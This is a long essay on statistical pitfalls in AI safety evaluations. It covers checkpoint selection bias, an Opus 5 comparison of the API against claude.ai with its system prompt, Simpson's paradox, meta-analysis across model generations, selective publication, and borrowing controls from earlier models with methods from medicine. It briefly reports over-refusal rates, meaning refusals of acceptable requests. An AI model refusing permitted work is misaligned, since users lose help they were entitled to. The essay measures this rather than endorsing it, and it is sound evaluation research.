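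Developers can still act on test results, because checkpoints do differ and choosing one that does better will often mean choosing a safer one. Testers who keep looking for new ways to make a model fail also give it less opportunity to learn a fixed list of cases, although a developer who stops when the testers run out of ideas has still selected a model that passes. The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of training decisions and run them once at the end. If the model fails and the developer fixes it, those tests have influenced the model too, and the next version needs new ones.

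System cards seldom give enough detail to judge how large this bias is. Anthropic says it tests multiple checkpoints during training and its results for Opus 5 come from the final one unless stated otherwise. To judge the bias, readers would also need to know how many checkpoints it compared on each test and whether the results affected which checkpoint it chose.

Attackers also respond to what a developer has done, so a defence tested only against old attacks can look stronger than it is.

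### The claude.ai system prompt

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes a comparison within one model generation that illustrates several of these problems. Anthropic tested the model on the API and on claude.ai, using a near-final version of the site's system prompt for the claude.ai tests.

| Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
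| Refusals of acceptable single requests | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations: | | |
| – child safety | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| – suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| – elections | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) |

The share of harmful responses to single requests fell 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%, while over-refusal rose fivefold from a very low level. Results on suicide and self-harm improved by 21 points, plus or minus about 13, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain. The prompt made no measurable difference on elections.

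The same contrast for Opus 4.8 shows a fall in harmful responses from 2.54% through the API without a system prompt to 1.21% on claude.ai. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in both settings, by 1.12 points through the API and 0.25 points on claude.ai. Someone who had only the API score for Opus 4.8 and the claude.ai score for Opus 5 would see harmful responses fall by 1.08 points and might wrongly conclude that the new model was safer.

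This comparison is stronger evidence about the prompt than any comparison between releases, because the model is the same in both columns. But the API scores combine results with and without thinking, while the claude.ai scores come only from runs with thinking. If the API score is a simple average of 97.5% with thinking and about 95.2% without, the prompt raised the harmless response rate by about one point, and thinking accounts for the rest of the 2.2-point difference. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the API results with thinking separately.

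The contrast also measures the effect of the whole prompt, which contains much more than safety instructions, so it can't show which instruction helped or whether a shorter prompt would work as well. It also leaves out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, which might have caught some of the harmful responses the prompt prevented.

Before the release, Anthropic revised the prompt to address behaviour it had seen in testing. The new instructions told the model not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, to keep its answers short where appropriate, and to make clear that it couldn't diagnose mental illness. Anthropic reports that the revision meaningfully reduced these problems, but a prompt written in response to failures on a test will probably do better on that test than in other conversations about the same subject. Testing the model with thinking enabled,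 with and without the prompt, on conversations written after the prompt was final would give a better estimate of how much the prompt helps users.

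## How averaging across generations can mislead

A developer that has tested an intervention in several generations will usually want one figure for all of them. The quickest way to get it is to pool all the responses given with the intervention, pool all those given without it, and compare the two groups, but this can make a useful intervention look harmful.

Suppose a developer tests generation A on an easy test and generation B on a hard one.

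| Unsafe answers | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Generation A, easy test | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Generation B, hard test | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Both added together | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |

The intervention lowers the unsafe rate in both generations, but in the pooled totals the rate is more than twice as high with the intervention as without it. Nine tenths of the results without the intervention come from the easy test, and nine tenths of the results with it come from the hard one, so the totals mostly compare an easy test with a hard one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could arise in ordinary development if most generation A tests left out the intervention because it was still experimental, and most generation B tests included it because it had become the default.

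Calculating the contrast within each generation before averaging avoids the paradox, because each response from B is then compared only with other responses from B. A common contrast is the odds ratio, the odds of an unsafe answer with the intervention divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means the intervention helps. The ratios here are 0.47 for A and 0.44 for B, and their weighted average is 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.66.

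Equal numbers of prompts would also prevent the reversal, but the totals would still mislead. With 500 prompts in every cell and the same four rates, the totals are 35% without the intervention and 22.5% with it. The odds ratio from those totals is 0.54, which makes the intervention look weaker than it was in either generation. This happens to odds ratios whenever one pools groups with very different starting rates.

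### Percentage points or odds

The intervention lowers the unsafe rate from 10% to 5% in generation A and from 60% to 40% in generation B. It seems four times as effective in B when measured in percentage points, but the two odds ratios are almost the same. Ratios of the rates favor different generations depending on whether they use unsafe or safe answers. The intervention cuts the share of unsafe answers by half in A and by a third in B, so A seems to benefit more. But it multiplies the share of safe answers by 1.06 in A and 1.5 in B, which makes B seem to benefit more.

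Medical researchers also have to choose between pooling ratios and pooling differences. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for reviewers at the medical research network Cochrane, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) report that ratios tend to vary less from trial to trial than differences in points. They advise against pooling differences unless there is a clear reason to expect them to be consistent. AI safety interventions may not behave like medical treatments, but starting rates vary so much between models and tests that the advice seems sensible here too.

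The choice of scale also affects how much each generation counts. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from separate studies, normally gives more weight to more precise results. In percentage points, A's result is more precise and gets 82% of the weight, and the pooled reduction is 7.7 points. In log-odds, A gets only 17% of the weight, and the pooled odds ratio is 0.45. For a new model that fails on 2% of prompts, subtracting 7.7 points would give a negative failure rate, while the odds ratio would predict a fall to about 0.9%. It is usually best to pool the odds ratios and then convert the result into points for a stated starting rate, because readers find points easier to understand.

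A model that never fails a test, with or without the intervention, provides no information about the odds ratio and drops out of the average. The newest models are the most likely to have no failures, so a pooled odds ratio may describe only the older ones. Deeks and colleagues discuss methods that work better when failures are rare, but none can recover an effect when a model has no failures in either condition.

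### One effect or a range of effects

The simplest kind of meta-analysis assumes that the intervention has exactly the same true effect in every generation. Statisticians call this a common-effect or fixed-effect model. If y is the estimated effect in one generation and SE is its standard error, a measure of sampling error, then

pooled effect = Σ(w × y) / Σw, where w = 1 / SE²

A random-effects model assumes instead that each generation has its own true effect, and that these effects vary around an average. The weights then include the variance between generations, τ² (tau squared):

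w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Adding the same τ² to every result's variance makes the weights more equal. In a Cochrane training example with five trials of hospital rehabilitation, the most precise trial's share of the weight falls from 39% to 34%, and the least precise trial's rises from 9% to 11%.

Suppose a developer has tested one intervention on five successive model generations and has a log odds ratio for each, with a standard error of 0.2, roughly what 500 prompts per condition would give. The last column of the table shows what each odds ratio would mean for a model that fails on 20% of prompts without the intervention.

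| Generation | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio | Unsafe rate with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2.0 | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| 2 | -1.6 | 0.20 | 4.8% |
| 3 | -1.0 | 0.37 | 8.4% |
| 4 | -0.4 | 0.67 | 14.4% |
| 5 | -0.1 | 0.90 | 18.4% |

The average log odds ratio is -1.02, which is an odds ratio of 0.36. A common-effect model, which assumes the five true effects are identical, gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.43. But the true effects clearly differ. The variance of the five estimates is 0.63, and sampling error explains only 0.04 of it (0.2²), so the variance of the true effects (τ²) is about 0.59. The random-effects interval, which accounts for this variance, is much wider, at 0.18 to 0.72.

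Even the upper end of that interval is a reduction of over a quarter in the odds, but the interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. The odds ratio in the newest generation is 0.90, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.34, so the intervention may be doing nothing there. A developer who applied the average to generation 5 would expect an unsafe rate of about 8% but get about 18%.

The usual interval for the average is also too narrow when there are few studies, because it is calculated as if the between-study variance, τ², were known. The adjusted method suggested in Cochrane's software for such cases gives an interval of 0.13 to 0.97, which barely excludes no effect.

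A prediction interval is more useful to someone deciding what to do with the next model. It estimates the range in which the true effect in a new generation would fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the average effect, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer studies. With t taken from the distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for five studies, the prediction interval runs from about 0.02 to 5.4. Deeks and colleagues' formula uses four degrees of freedom, which gives an interval of 0.03 to 3.8. Under either interval, the intervention might almost eliminate unsafe answers in the next model or make them several times more likely. Deeks and colleagues warn that these intervals are unreliable when there are few studies and suggest having at least five, which is the number in this example.

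Researchers often pool results without accounting for variation between studies. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that hadn't used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the effects potentially varied by a moderate or large amount, and the reviewers hadn't justified ignoring this variation.

Many meta-analyses instead report I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance. Here it is 0.59 / 0.63, or 94%. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much the effects vary, though people tend to take a high I² to mean that they vary a lot. Suppose a developer runs very large tests, with standard errors of 0.02, on an intervention whose odds ratio is rarely more than 10% from its average. I² would be 86%, although the variation has no practical importance. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* makes the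 same point by analogy with exam marks, where the standard deviation and prediction interval show how much the students' marks differ.

Averaging published results can also mislead because some models are studied far more than others. Suppose researchers had published ten studies of generation 1, five of generation 2, three of generation 3 and one each of the last two, with the effects in the table. A simple average over the 20 studies would give an odds ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.36. The studies would also cover only five generations, so they would provide less evidence about how the effect varies between generations than a reader might expect from 20 studies.

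### Adding a trend

The order of the generations is the most important thing about these five results, but none of the calculations so far used it. Shuffling the results would not change the average, I² or the prediction interval.

Meta-regression takes it into account by fitting a line through the effects:

log odds ratio = -2.52 + 0.5 × generation

The slope has a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.62. The odds ratio is multiplied by about 1.65 with each release, so the benefit shrinks. The remaining scatter around the line is no more than chance would produce, so the trend across releases accounts for the variation that the random-effects model treated as unexplained.

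But the line also predicts a log odds ratio of 0.48 in generation 6, which would mean the intervention raised the odds of an unsafe answer by over 60%. The effect could just as well be levelling off near zero, since it changed by only 0.3 between the last two generations. Five points are too few to tell which. Deeks and colleagues say researchers should generally not consider meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and few developers have tested one intervention in ten generations.

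A clear trend across generations can also be attributed to the wrong cause. If the developer revised the test at every release, model generation and test version are confounded, meaning they change together and no regression can separate their effects. The intervention might be failing on newer models, or it might work as well as ever on the old prompts but not on the new ones.

A single change of test is less damaging. If the developer switched tests between generations 3 and 4, the results on each test still provide some evidence of a trend. Assuming a linear trend, the estimated slope is 0.46 per generation and the estimated effect of the switch is 0.13. However, the interval for the switch runs from about -0.6 to 0.8, so the new test may have hidden much of the intervention's benefit or made it look larger than it was. Running both tests on one model would measure the effect of the switch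 far more precisely.

Deeks and colleagues say that a relationship between the effect and the year of publication is seldom informative in itself. The same is true of a generation number, which is only a label for whatever changed between releases. A better moderator (a characteristic that may change the size of an effect) would be something that could explain the decline, such as whether the model's training already covered the same attacks.

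The failure rate without the intervention is always available as another moderator, but using it can create a spurious correlation because the effect is calculated from that same rate. If a model happens to do unusually badly on the run without the intervention, its starting rate and the intervention's apparent benefit both go up. Measuring the starting rate in a separate run would avoid this.

Comparisons within a generation are also more reliable than comparisons between generations for finding out where an intervention works less well. A developer who suspects that the intervention works badly against attacks hidden in images can run text and image attacks on every model, with and without the intervention. If the intervention helps less against image attacks in every generation, other differences between the models are unlikely to explain the pattern.

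### Borrowing information from other generations

A hierarchical model is a compromise between averaging all the generations and treating each one separately. It starts from the same assumption as a random-effects meta-analysis, that the true effects vary around an average, and uses the average to adjust each generation's own estimate:

adjusted effect = B × own result + (1 − B) × average, where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

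This is called partial pooling. In the example, B is 0.94, so the result for generation 5 moves only from -0.10 to -0.16. If the developer had tested generation 5 on about 20 prompts per condition, its standard error would be about 0.8 and B would be 0.48. With the same average and τ², the estimate would then move to -0.58. The odds ratio would go from 0.90 to 0.56, and nearly all of the apparent benefit would come from older models.

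The adjustment is reasonable if the generations are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, an analyst would have no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. That might be true of similar models released at the same time by different companies. It is harder to believe of successive generations, since each is built to improve on the last. An analyst can include the trend in the statistical model, so that only the departures from the trend have to be exchangeable. The estimate for generation 5 would then move towards the trend line's value of -0.02 instead of the overall average of -1.02.

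*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst states in advance how plausible different values are (the prior) and then updates this with the data. It was designed for evaluations with a nested structure, where repeated answers belong to questions, questions to topics and topics to broader domains, and for expensive tests that may have fewer than 20 results each.

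In one worked case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. A hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval that better reflects how little two domains can show about performance in general.

This example pools subject areas for a single model and doesn't involve a safety intervention. Anyone who adapted its method to pool generations would have to reconsider the prior. Luettgau and colleagues' prior for the variation between domains favors a standard deviation below about 0.2 in log-odds. Their two domains differ by 1.8, but they had thousands of questions, so the data easily outweighed the prior. Data from five generations would not outweigh it so completely. In the generations example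 above, the same prior would lower the most likely standard deviation between generations from 0.77 to about 0.32, and the odds ratio for generation 5 from 0.90 to about 0.70. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, which should reveal this problem.

The rule for declaring two models equivalent is more worrying. It applies when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old model has an unsafe rate between 9% and 11%, and its successor fails 3 of 30 prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 3% to 24%. Under the rule, they would count as equivalent even though the successor might be failing twice as often. A small test should make equivalence harder to claim, but under this rule it can make it easier. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to claim equivalence only if the interval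 for the difference between the models excludes differences that large.

These are reasons to use hierarchical models carefully rather than avoid them. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore the nested structure gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. It also notes that AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models.

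### Has therapy for depression stopped working?

No published meta-analysis of AI safety interventions appears to use model generation as a moderator. Other fields have used calendar time in a similar way, and the results are not encouraging.

The best-known dispute is about cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats depression by changing unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. In *The effects of cognitive behavioral therapy as an anti-depressive treatment is falling* (2015), Johnsen and Friborg used meta-regression on 70 studies from 1977 to 2014 to test whether the effect changed with the year of publication. They concluded that it had declined. One explanation they offered, quoted by the British Psychological Society, was that patients had lost some faith in the therapy as less flattering research became widely known.

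The studies differed in design, which matters more than their dates. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, only 17 of the 70 were randomised trials. National Elf Service's *Crisis of faith*, written by someone who was working on a re-analysis, notes that some of the others had no control group. A study without a control group measures how much patients improved during treatment, including any improvement they would have made anyway. Crediting all of that improvement to the therapy is like crediting the whole difference between two model releases to one intervention. If the mix of patients or study designs changes over the years, the apparent effect can change even if the therapy works as well as before.

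Cristea, Stefan and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of cognitive behavioral therapy are not systematically falling*, redid the analysis with only randomised trials and searched for additional ones. The year made no significant difference in some of their models. In others it did, but the trend appeared only in American studies, and they concluded that the linear fall was most likely spurious.

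Ljótsson and colleagues fitted a line that could bend and found that the decline in the therapy's effect had stopped by 1995. Friborg and Johnsen re-examined both criticisms in *The Effect of Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy as an Antidepressive Treatment Is Falling* (2017) and, as the title suggests, stood by their claim. The National Elf Service's *Battle of the meta-analyses* sums up the three positions: the therapy is still losing its effect, it lost some of its effect between 1977 and 1995, or it is as effective as ever.

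The re-analysis limited to randomised trials seems the most convincing because those trials all had comparison groups. But even with decades of trials and two well-known depression scales, the researchers in this dispute couldn't agree on whether the effect had changed. Developers who replace their tests every few releases have much less evidence to work with.

Koricheva (2013) notes that average effects in ecology can also shift over time because research methods and the subjects under study change. In *Temporal instability of evidence base*, Koricheva and Kulinskaya warn that a conservation policy may rest on an average that later studies no longer support.

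### Release date, test date and age

Psychologists have used cross-temporal meta-analysis to study differences between generations of people. They collect the average scores on a questionnaire from studies of, say, college students in different years, and check whether the averages rise or fall. A rise might mean that people born later are different, or that something in those years affected people of all ages. The method can't separate these explanations, because students of the same age in a later year were also born later.

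AI models have the same three variables:

test date = release date + time since release

If each developer tests its models at release, each model's release date and test date are nearly the same. A trend in the scores could then come from changes in the models or in the tests, judges and norms.

Testing old and new models on the same day removes differences in test date, but attackers have had more time to find the older models' weaknesses because those models have been public for longer. A set of current jailbreaks may therefore make old models look worse than they were at release. Testing each model on both the attacks from the time of its release and current ones would help show how much of the difference between models comes from attackers' extra time.

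Correlations between generation averages can also make an improvement seem larger than it is. If the average unsafe rates of five generations are 12%, 11.5%, 11%, 10.5% and 10%, the correlation with release order is a perfect -1, but the rate has fallen by only two percentage points.

### Results that nobody publishes

Every average described so far assumes that the available results are a fair sample. Developers choose which tests to put in a system card, and they have little reason to describe an intervention that didn't work. They may also stop testing an intervention once it stops helping, which leaves results only from the generations where it helped.

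Suppose an intervention has a true log odds ratio of -0.2 in every generation, an 18% reduction in the odds. Developers test it many times, each with a standard error of 0.2, and publish only the statistically significant improvements. About one test in six would be published, and the published results would average -0.5, a 39% reduction. Pooling more of these results would narrow the confidence interval around -0.5 without bringing the average closer to -0.2.

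The published results would also have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, less than half of what chance alone normally produces, because the unimpressive results are missing. I² would usually be zero, which a reader might take to mean that the intervention works equally well in every model.

Selective publication can also create a false decline. If the first test of this intervention was small, with a standard error of 0.5, only a lucky result would have been significant, and such results average about -1.2. If developers then reported every later test, those results would average -0.2. The intervention would seem to have lost most of its effect after the first generation, even though the effect had never changed.

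A random-effects model can worsen the bias from selective reporting, because it gives relatively more weight to small studies, where selection has the largest effect. Olsson-Collentine (2023) calls for meta-analyses to assess the risk of selective reporting in the studies they include, and for researchers to register their analysis choices before they begin. A developer could likewise publish a list of the tests and interventions it plans to report before running them, and then report them all.

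### When not to pool

Deeks and colleagues list "Do not do a meta-analysis" as one way to deal with varying results. They say an average may mislead if the results vary considerably, particularly if some studies find a benefit and others find harm. Researchers can still collect the studies and present them side by side.

They also advise against removing a study because its result doesn't fit. This can introduce bias, since it is nearly always possible to find something unusual about a study after the fact. Analysts also shouldn't use a statistical test for variation between studies to choose between the common-effect and random-effects models. A random-effects model gives the right average only if the studies' biases roughly cancel out. That is unlikely if, for example, each new test includes more attacks designed to beat the intervention, because all the biases would then point the same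 way.

In the five-generation example, all five estimates suggest a benefit, but a single average would still be a poor summary. The developer should show the five odds ratios in order, label each with the test that produced it, and give the newest the most prominence. The prediction interval from these results runs from almost complete protection to serious harm. For a decision about generation 6, the developer would therefore learn more from testing that model on 500 prompts with the intervention and 500 without it than from all five earlier results.

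## Using earlier models as the comparison group

The best comparison for a new model with an intervention is the same model without it, but testers can't always get that version. If the intervention is part of training, producing the untreated version takes a second training run. If the model can carry out cyber attacks, running it without safeguards may be dangerous even inside the company that built it. Outside researchers usually get only the finished product. In these cases, testers may have to use an earlier model as the control, or combine its results with those from a short test of the untreated new model.

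Medical researchers call earlier patients used this way historical controls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a drug trial to have a control group treated at the same time. But in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (2021), Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues found 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, in selected fields outside cancer, where the agency accepted controls from outside the trial. Its reasons included the rarity of the disease and the ethics of giving placebos to seriously ill patients. Only 11% of these approvals relied on patients from a previous clinical study, the closest equivalent to an earlier model's results on the same test.

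ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, takes a similar position in its E10 guideline. As Jahanshahi and colleagues summarise it, most trials need a concurrent control group to minimise bias. External controls are easiest to defend when a disease has high and predictable mortality. If nearly every patient used to die within a year, a few dozen survivors are convincing evidence even without a concurrent control group. The AI equivalent would be a jailbreak that had worked about 90% of the time on each of the last five models. Few jailbreaks are that predictable, because developers try to block them.

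No published AI safety evaluation appears to have used the statistical methods that medicine developed for historical controls, so applying them to AI models is only a proposal. These methods assume that the untreated old and new models are exchangeable. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because developers try to make each release safer than the last.

### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock listed six conditions that a historical control group should meet. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) quotes them and applies them to hospital records. The table applies them to the case where an old model stands in for the untreated version of a new one.

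| Pocock's condition | A typical pair of releases |
|---|---|
| Both control groups received the same, precisely defined treatment | Often fails, because the old model has different safety training and safeguards |
| The earlier study was recent and had the same entry requirements | Holds if both models took the same fixed test a few months apart |
| Both studies evaluated the treatment in the same way | Holds if the judge, the norm and the number of attempts were the same |
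| Important patient characteristics were similar | Holds for the prompts, fails for the models |
| The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators | Usually holds when a developer compares its own models |
| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | Almost always fails |

A developer can easily meet the fifth condition, which hospital records can't. A careful developer can also meet the second and third, if necessary by first linking old and new scores to a common scale. The conditions that concern the model itself are harder to meet.

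The fourth condition is awkward to apply because a safety test has no exact equivalent of a patient. If each prompt counts as a patient, 1,000 prompts make a large control group, and a tester can match them perfectly by reusing them. But the result also depends on the model. All 1,000 answers come from one model, so they measure its failure rate precisely but provide very little information about a different model's.

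Harton and colleagues weight each patient from outside the trial by how closely that patient resembles those in it. A tester could weight prompts in a similar way. If hacking requests made up 30% of the old test and 60% of the new one, the tester could give more weight to the old model's answers to those requests. This would correct for the different mix of prompts, but not for differences in how the two models answer them.

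Cancer researchers raised a more general objection decades ago. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* cites the statistician Schneiderman's point that historical controls almost require researchers to know everything that determines how patients respond. The paper adds that researchers hardly ever know this much, and that new treatments can look better because patients have started coming to university hospitals earlier. AI developers know more about their models than doctors know about their patients, but they still can't list everything in a new training run that affects safety.

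### Giving old data a fixed weight

A hybrid control combines a small untreated run of the new model with results from an older one. Suppose a new model with an intervention gives 10 unsafe answers to 200 prompts, or 5%. The developer can run only 50 prompts on the untreated version, which gives 9 unsafe answers, or 18%. The previous generation, also untreated, gave 80 in 1,000, or 8%.

Ibrahim and Chen's power prior, published in 2000, lets the tester count each old answer as a fraction of a new one. Its formula is

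prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a × initial prior(θ)

Here θ is the unsafe rate without the intervention, L is the likelihood (how probable the old data would be for each value of θ), and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The likelihood for the old model is proportional to θ^80 × (1 − θ)^920. Raising it to the power 0.1 gives θ^8 × (1 − θ)^92, as if the old model had given 8 unsafe answers in 100. Ignoring the initial prior, the estimated control rate is therefore

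(9 + 80a) / (50 + 1,000a)

| Weight on the old data | Control answers, after weighting | Control rate | Estimated benefit, in points (approximate 95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 18% | 13 (± 11) |
| 0.1 | 150 | 11.3% | 6.3 (± 5.9) |
| 1 | 1,050 | 8.5% | 3.5 (± 3.5) |

Giving the old model's data full weight cuts the margin of error by two thirds, but it also cuts the estimated benefit by almost three quarters. Even with a weight of 0.1, the old model supplies two thirds of the control data. The margins assume the chosen weight is right, so they leave out the main source of uncertainty. A developer who chose the weight after seeing this table could report almost any benefit from 3.5 to 13 points.

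FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) asks companies to specify and justify in advance the weight given to borrowed results, then show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable choices. It also suggests settling the method before seeing those results, where possible. These steps don't determine which weight to use, which *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes as an open question since the power prior was introduced.

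In this example a large weight is hard to defend. If the untreated new model's true failure rate were 8%, the chance of nine or more failures in 50 prompts would be less than 2%. The developer would do better to run another 150 prompts on the untreated new model. If the rate stayed at 18%, the margin of error would fall to about six points, roughly what a weight of 0.1 achieves, without relying on the old model.

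AI testers can often run more new controls instead of borrowing results from earlier models. Medical researchers borrow old controls because patients are scarce, but a tester who can run an untreated model on 50 prompts can usually run it on 200. Borrowing is more useful when each result takes a lot of time or work, for example because a task takes an agent hours or an expert has to read every answer.

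### When old and new controls agree

Suppose instead that the untreated run had produced 4 unsafe answers in 50, exactly the old model's 8%. The untreated new model could still be much safer or much less safe than the old one, because the 95% interval for 4 in 50 runs from about 2% to 19%. The matching rates would therefore not show that the two models are interchangeable or justify pooling all the results.

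A run this short would usually miss even a large difference. It takes about nine failures in 50 to give reasonably strong evidence that the new model's rate is above 8%. If the true rate had doubled to 16%, the run would produce at least that many only 41% of the time. A fall is even harder to detect, because only a run with no failures would be strong evidence of one. If the true rate had halved to 4%, the run would have no failures 13% of the time.

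Missing a fall in the failure rate between models is the more serious mistake for a developer trying to show that an intervention works. Suppose the new model fails 4% of the time with or without the intervention. On average, it would give 8 unsafe answers in 200 with the intervention and 2 in 50 without it. Adding the old model's 80 unsafe answers in 1,000 at full weight raises the control rate to 7.8%, so a useless intervention appears to prevent almost half of the unsafe answers. More often than not, the result would be statistically significant.

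Medical statisticians know this problem well from borrowing control data from earlier trials. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that borrowing can bias estimates, increase false positives and reduce power when old and current controls disagree. According to *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, borrowing cannot increase power while keeping strict control of false positives, although some methods limit the damage.

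Those methods mostly let the data determine how much to borrow. FDA calls this dynamic discounting, as opposed to static discounting, which uses a fixed weight. The normalized power prior, for example, estimates the weight as another unknown. Suppose the tester initially treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so the average is 0.5. After 4 failures in 50, which exactly matches the old rate, the average rises only to 0.52. After 9 in 50, it falls only to about 0.4. Fifty prompts contain so little information about the weight that the estimate stays close to the starting assumption.

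A larger sample causes a different problem. *ANPP* (2024) reports earlier work showing that, as the data grow, the estimated weight on the old data goes to zero if there is any discrepancy between old and new. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) adds that the weight doesn't converge to one even when the two agree. Two generations of a model will almost always differ a little, so with enough data this method would discard the older generation's results, though by then the tester wouldn't need them.

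### Allowing for differences between generations

*Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) notes that such priors don't directly include a parameter for how well the old and new data agree. Commensurate priors, which Hobbs and colleagues developed in 2011, do. A simple version is

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, s²)

where each θ is now the log-odds of an unsafe answer from an untreated model, and s is the typical difference between generations. If s is 0.5, the new model's odds will be within a factor of 1.65 of the old model's about two thirds of the time.

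With that value, the estimated control rate in the example is about 14% and the benefit is about 9 points. The old model's 1,000 answers count as much as about 52 answers from the new one. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, and FDA recommends reporting it. A million old answers would count as only about 54, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the models differ. This approach fits model releases much better than a fixed weight of 10%, which would count a million old answers as 100,000.

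The tester can estimate s instead of choosing it, but one old model and a short run provide little to estimate it from. Results from several earlier generations help more. The meta-analytic-predictive prior, associated with Neuenschwander and colleagues' work of 2010, assumes

θ_1, …, θ_k, θ_new ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The analyst estimates the average μ and the variance τ² from k earlier untreated models, as in a random-effects meta-analysis, uses them to predict θ_new, and then updates the prediction with the new model's results. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) covers the case of one earlier study. A single result can't show how much results vary, so the analyst needs an assumption about τ from elsewhere.

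The formula treats the generations as exchangeable, so it ignores their order. Suppose five successive untreated models fail 20%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% of the time. The prior for the sixth is centred on about 12%, whereas continuing the trend would give about 6%. If the sixth model does fail 6% of the time and its new intervention has no effect, a tester who relies on the prior will wrongly conclude that the intervention halved the failures.

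Schmidli and colleagues added some protection in 2014 with a robust version, a mixture of two priors:

w × (prior from old data) + (1 − w) × (vague prior)

The weight w is the tester's initial probability that the old data apply to the new model. If the new results conflict with the old ones, the mixture shifts towards the vague prior, and the old data have less influence on the estimate.

When there are few new results, this method puts too much weight on their agreement with the old data. In a simple example, the old-data part uses the previous model's 1,000 answers at full weight, the vague part treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and w starts at 50%. After 9 failures in 50 answers, the probability that the old data apply falls to 40%, and the estimated control rate is 15%. After 4 failures in 50, that probability rises to 91%, even though a run of 50 would usually fail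 to detect that the rate had halved or doubled.

The jump happens because the vague prior gives a failure rate of 70% the same weight as one of 7%, so almost any result near 8% favours the old data. If the prior covered only rates up to 50%, the two probabilities would be 25% and 84%. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) is about how to choose these settings. Safety testers would need to check their choices by simulating new models that are somewhat safer or less safe than the old one.

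FDA also notes that borrowing the result of a randomised comparison usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing a control group's results. Its draft gives the example of Rebyota, which was approved in 2022 for recurrent gut infections and whose main trial borrowed from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. A safety tester could likewise borrow an intervention's odds ratio from the previous generation instead of the previous model's failure rate. The intervention's effect may still have changed between generations, but it no longer automatically looks better when the new model is safer for other reasons.

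European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) proposes guidance on external controls and says that data sources need to be exchangeable and measurements compatible.

### Controls from earlier in the same trial

A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. If treatment 2 joins a year after treatment 1, the patients already assigned to the control group are non-concurrent controls for treatment 2, because they could never have received it. They were in the same trial as the later controls, which makes them a better comparison than most historical controls, but standard care or the mix of patients may have changed since they joined.

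Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, studied a way to correct for this. Treatment 1 runs in both periods, so the change in its patients' results shows how much outcomes have shifted over time. The method adds that change to the early control group's result:

adjusted old control = old control + (treatment 1 later − treatment 1 earlier)

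It then averages this figure with the result for the concurrent controls. As with difference-in-differences, the estimate is unbiased if the time trend is the same in every group and additive on the scale of the analysis. The trend doesn't have to be a sudden step or a straight line. If the groups have different trends, false positives can become more common.

The gain in precision is modest. If the early and late periods are the same size and the control group and treatment 1 always have equal numbers, the adjusted estimate has 25% less variance than one from concurrent controls alone. If those two groups stay equal, even an unlimited number of early patients couldn't reduce the variance by more than half. The tester could let treatment 1 have its own trend instead of assuming equal trends, but then the old controls would have no effect on the estimate.

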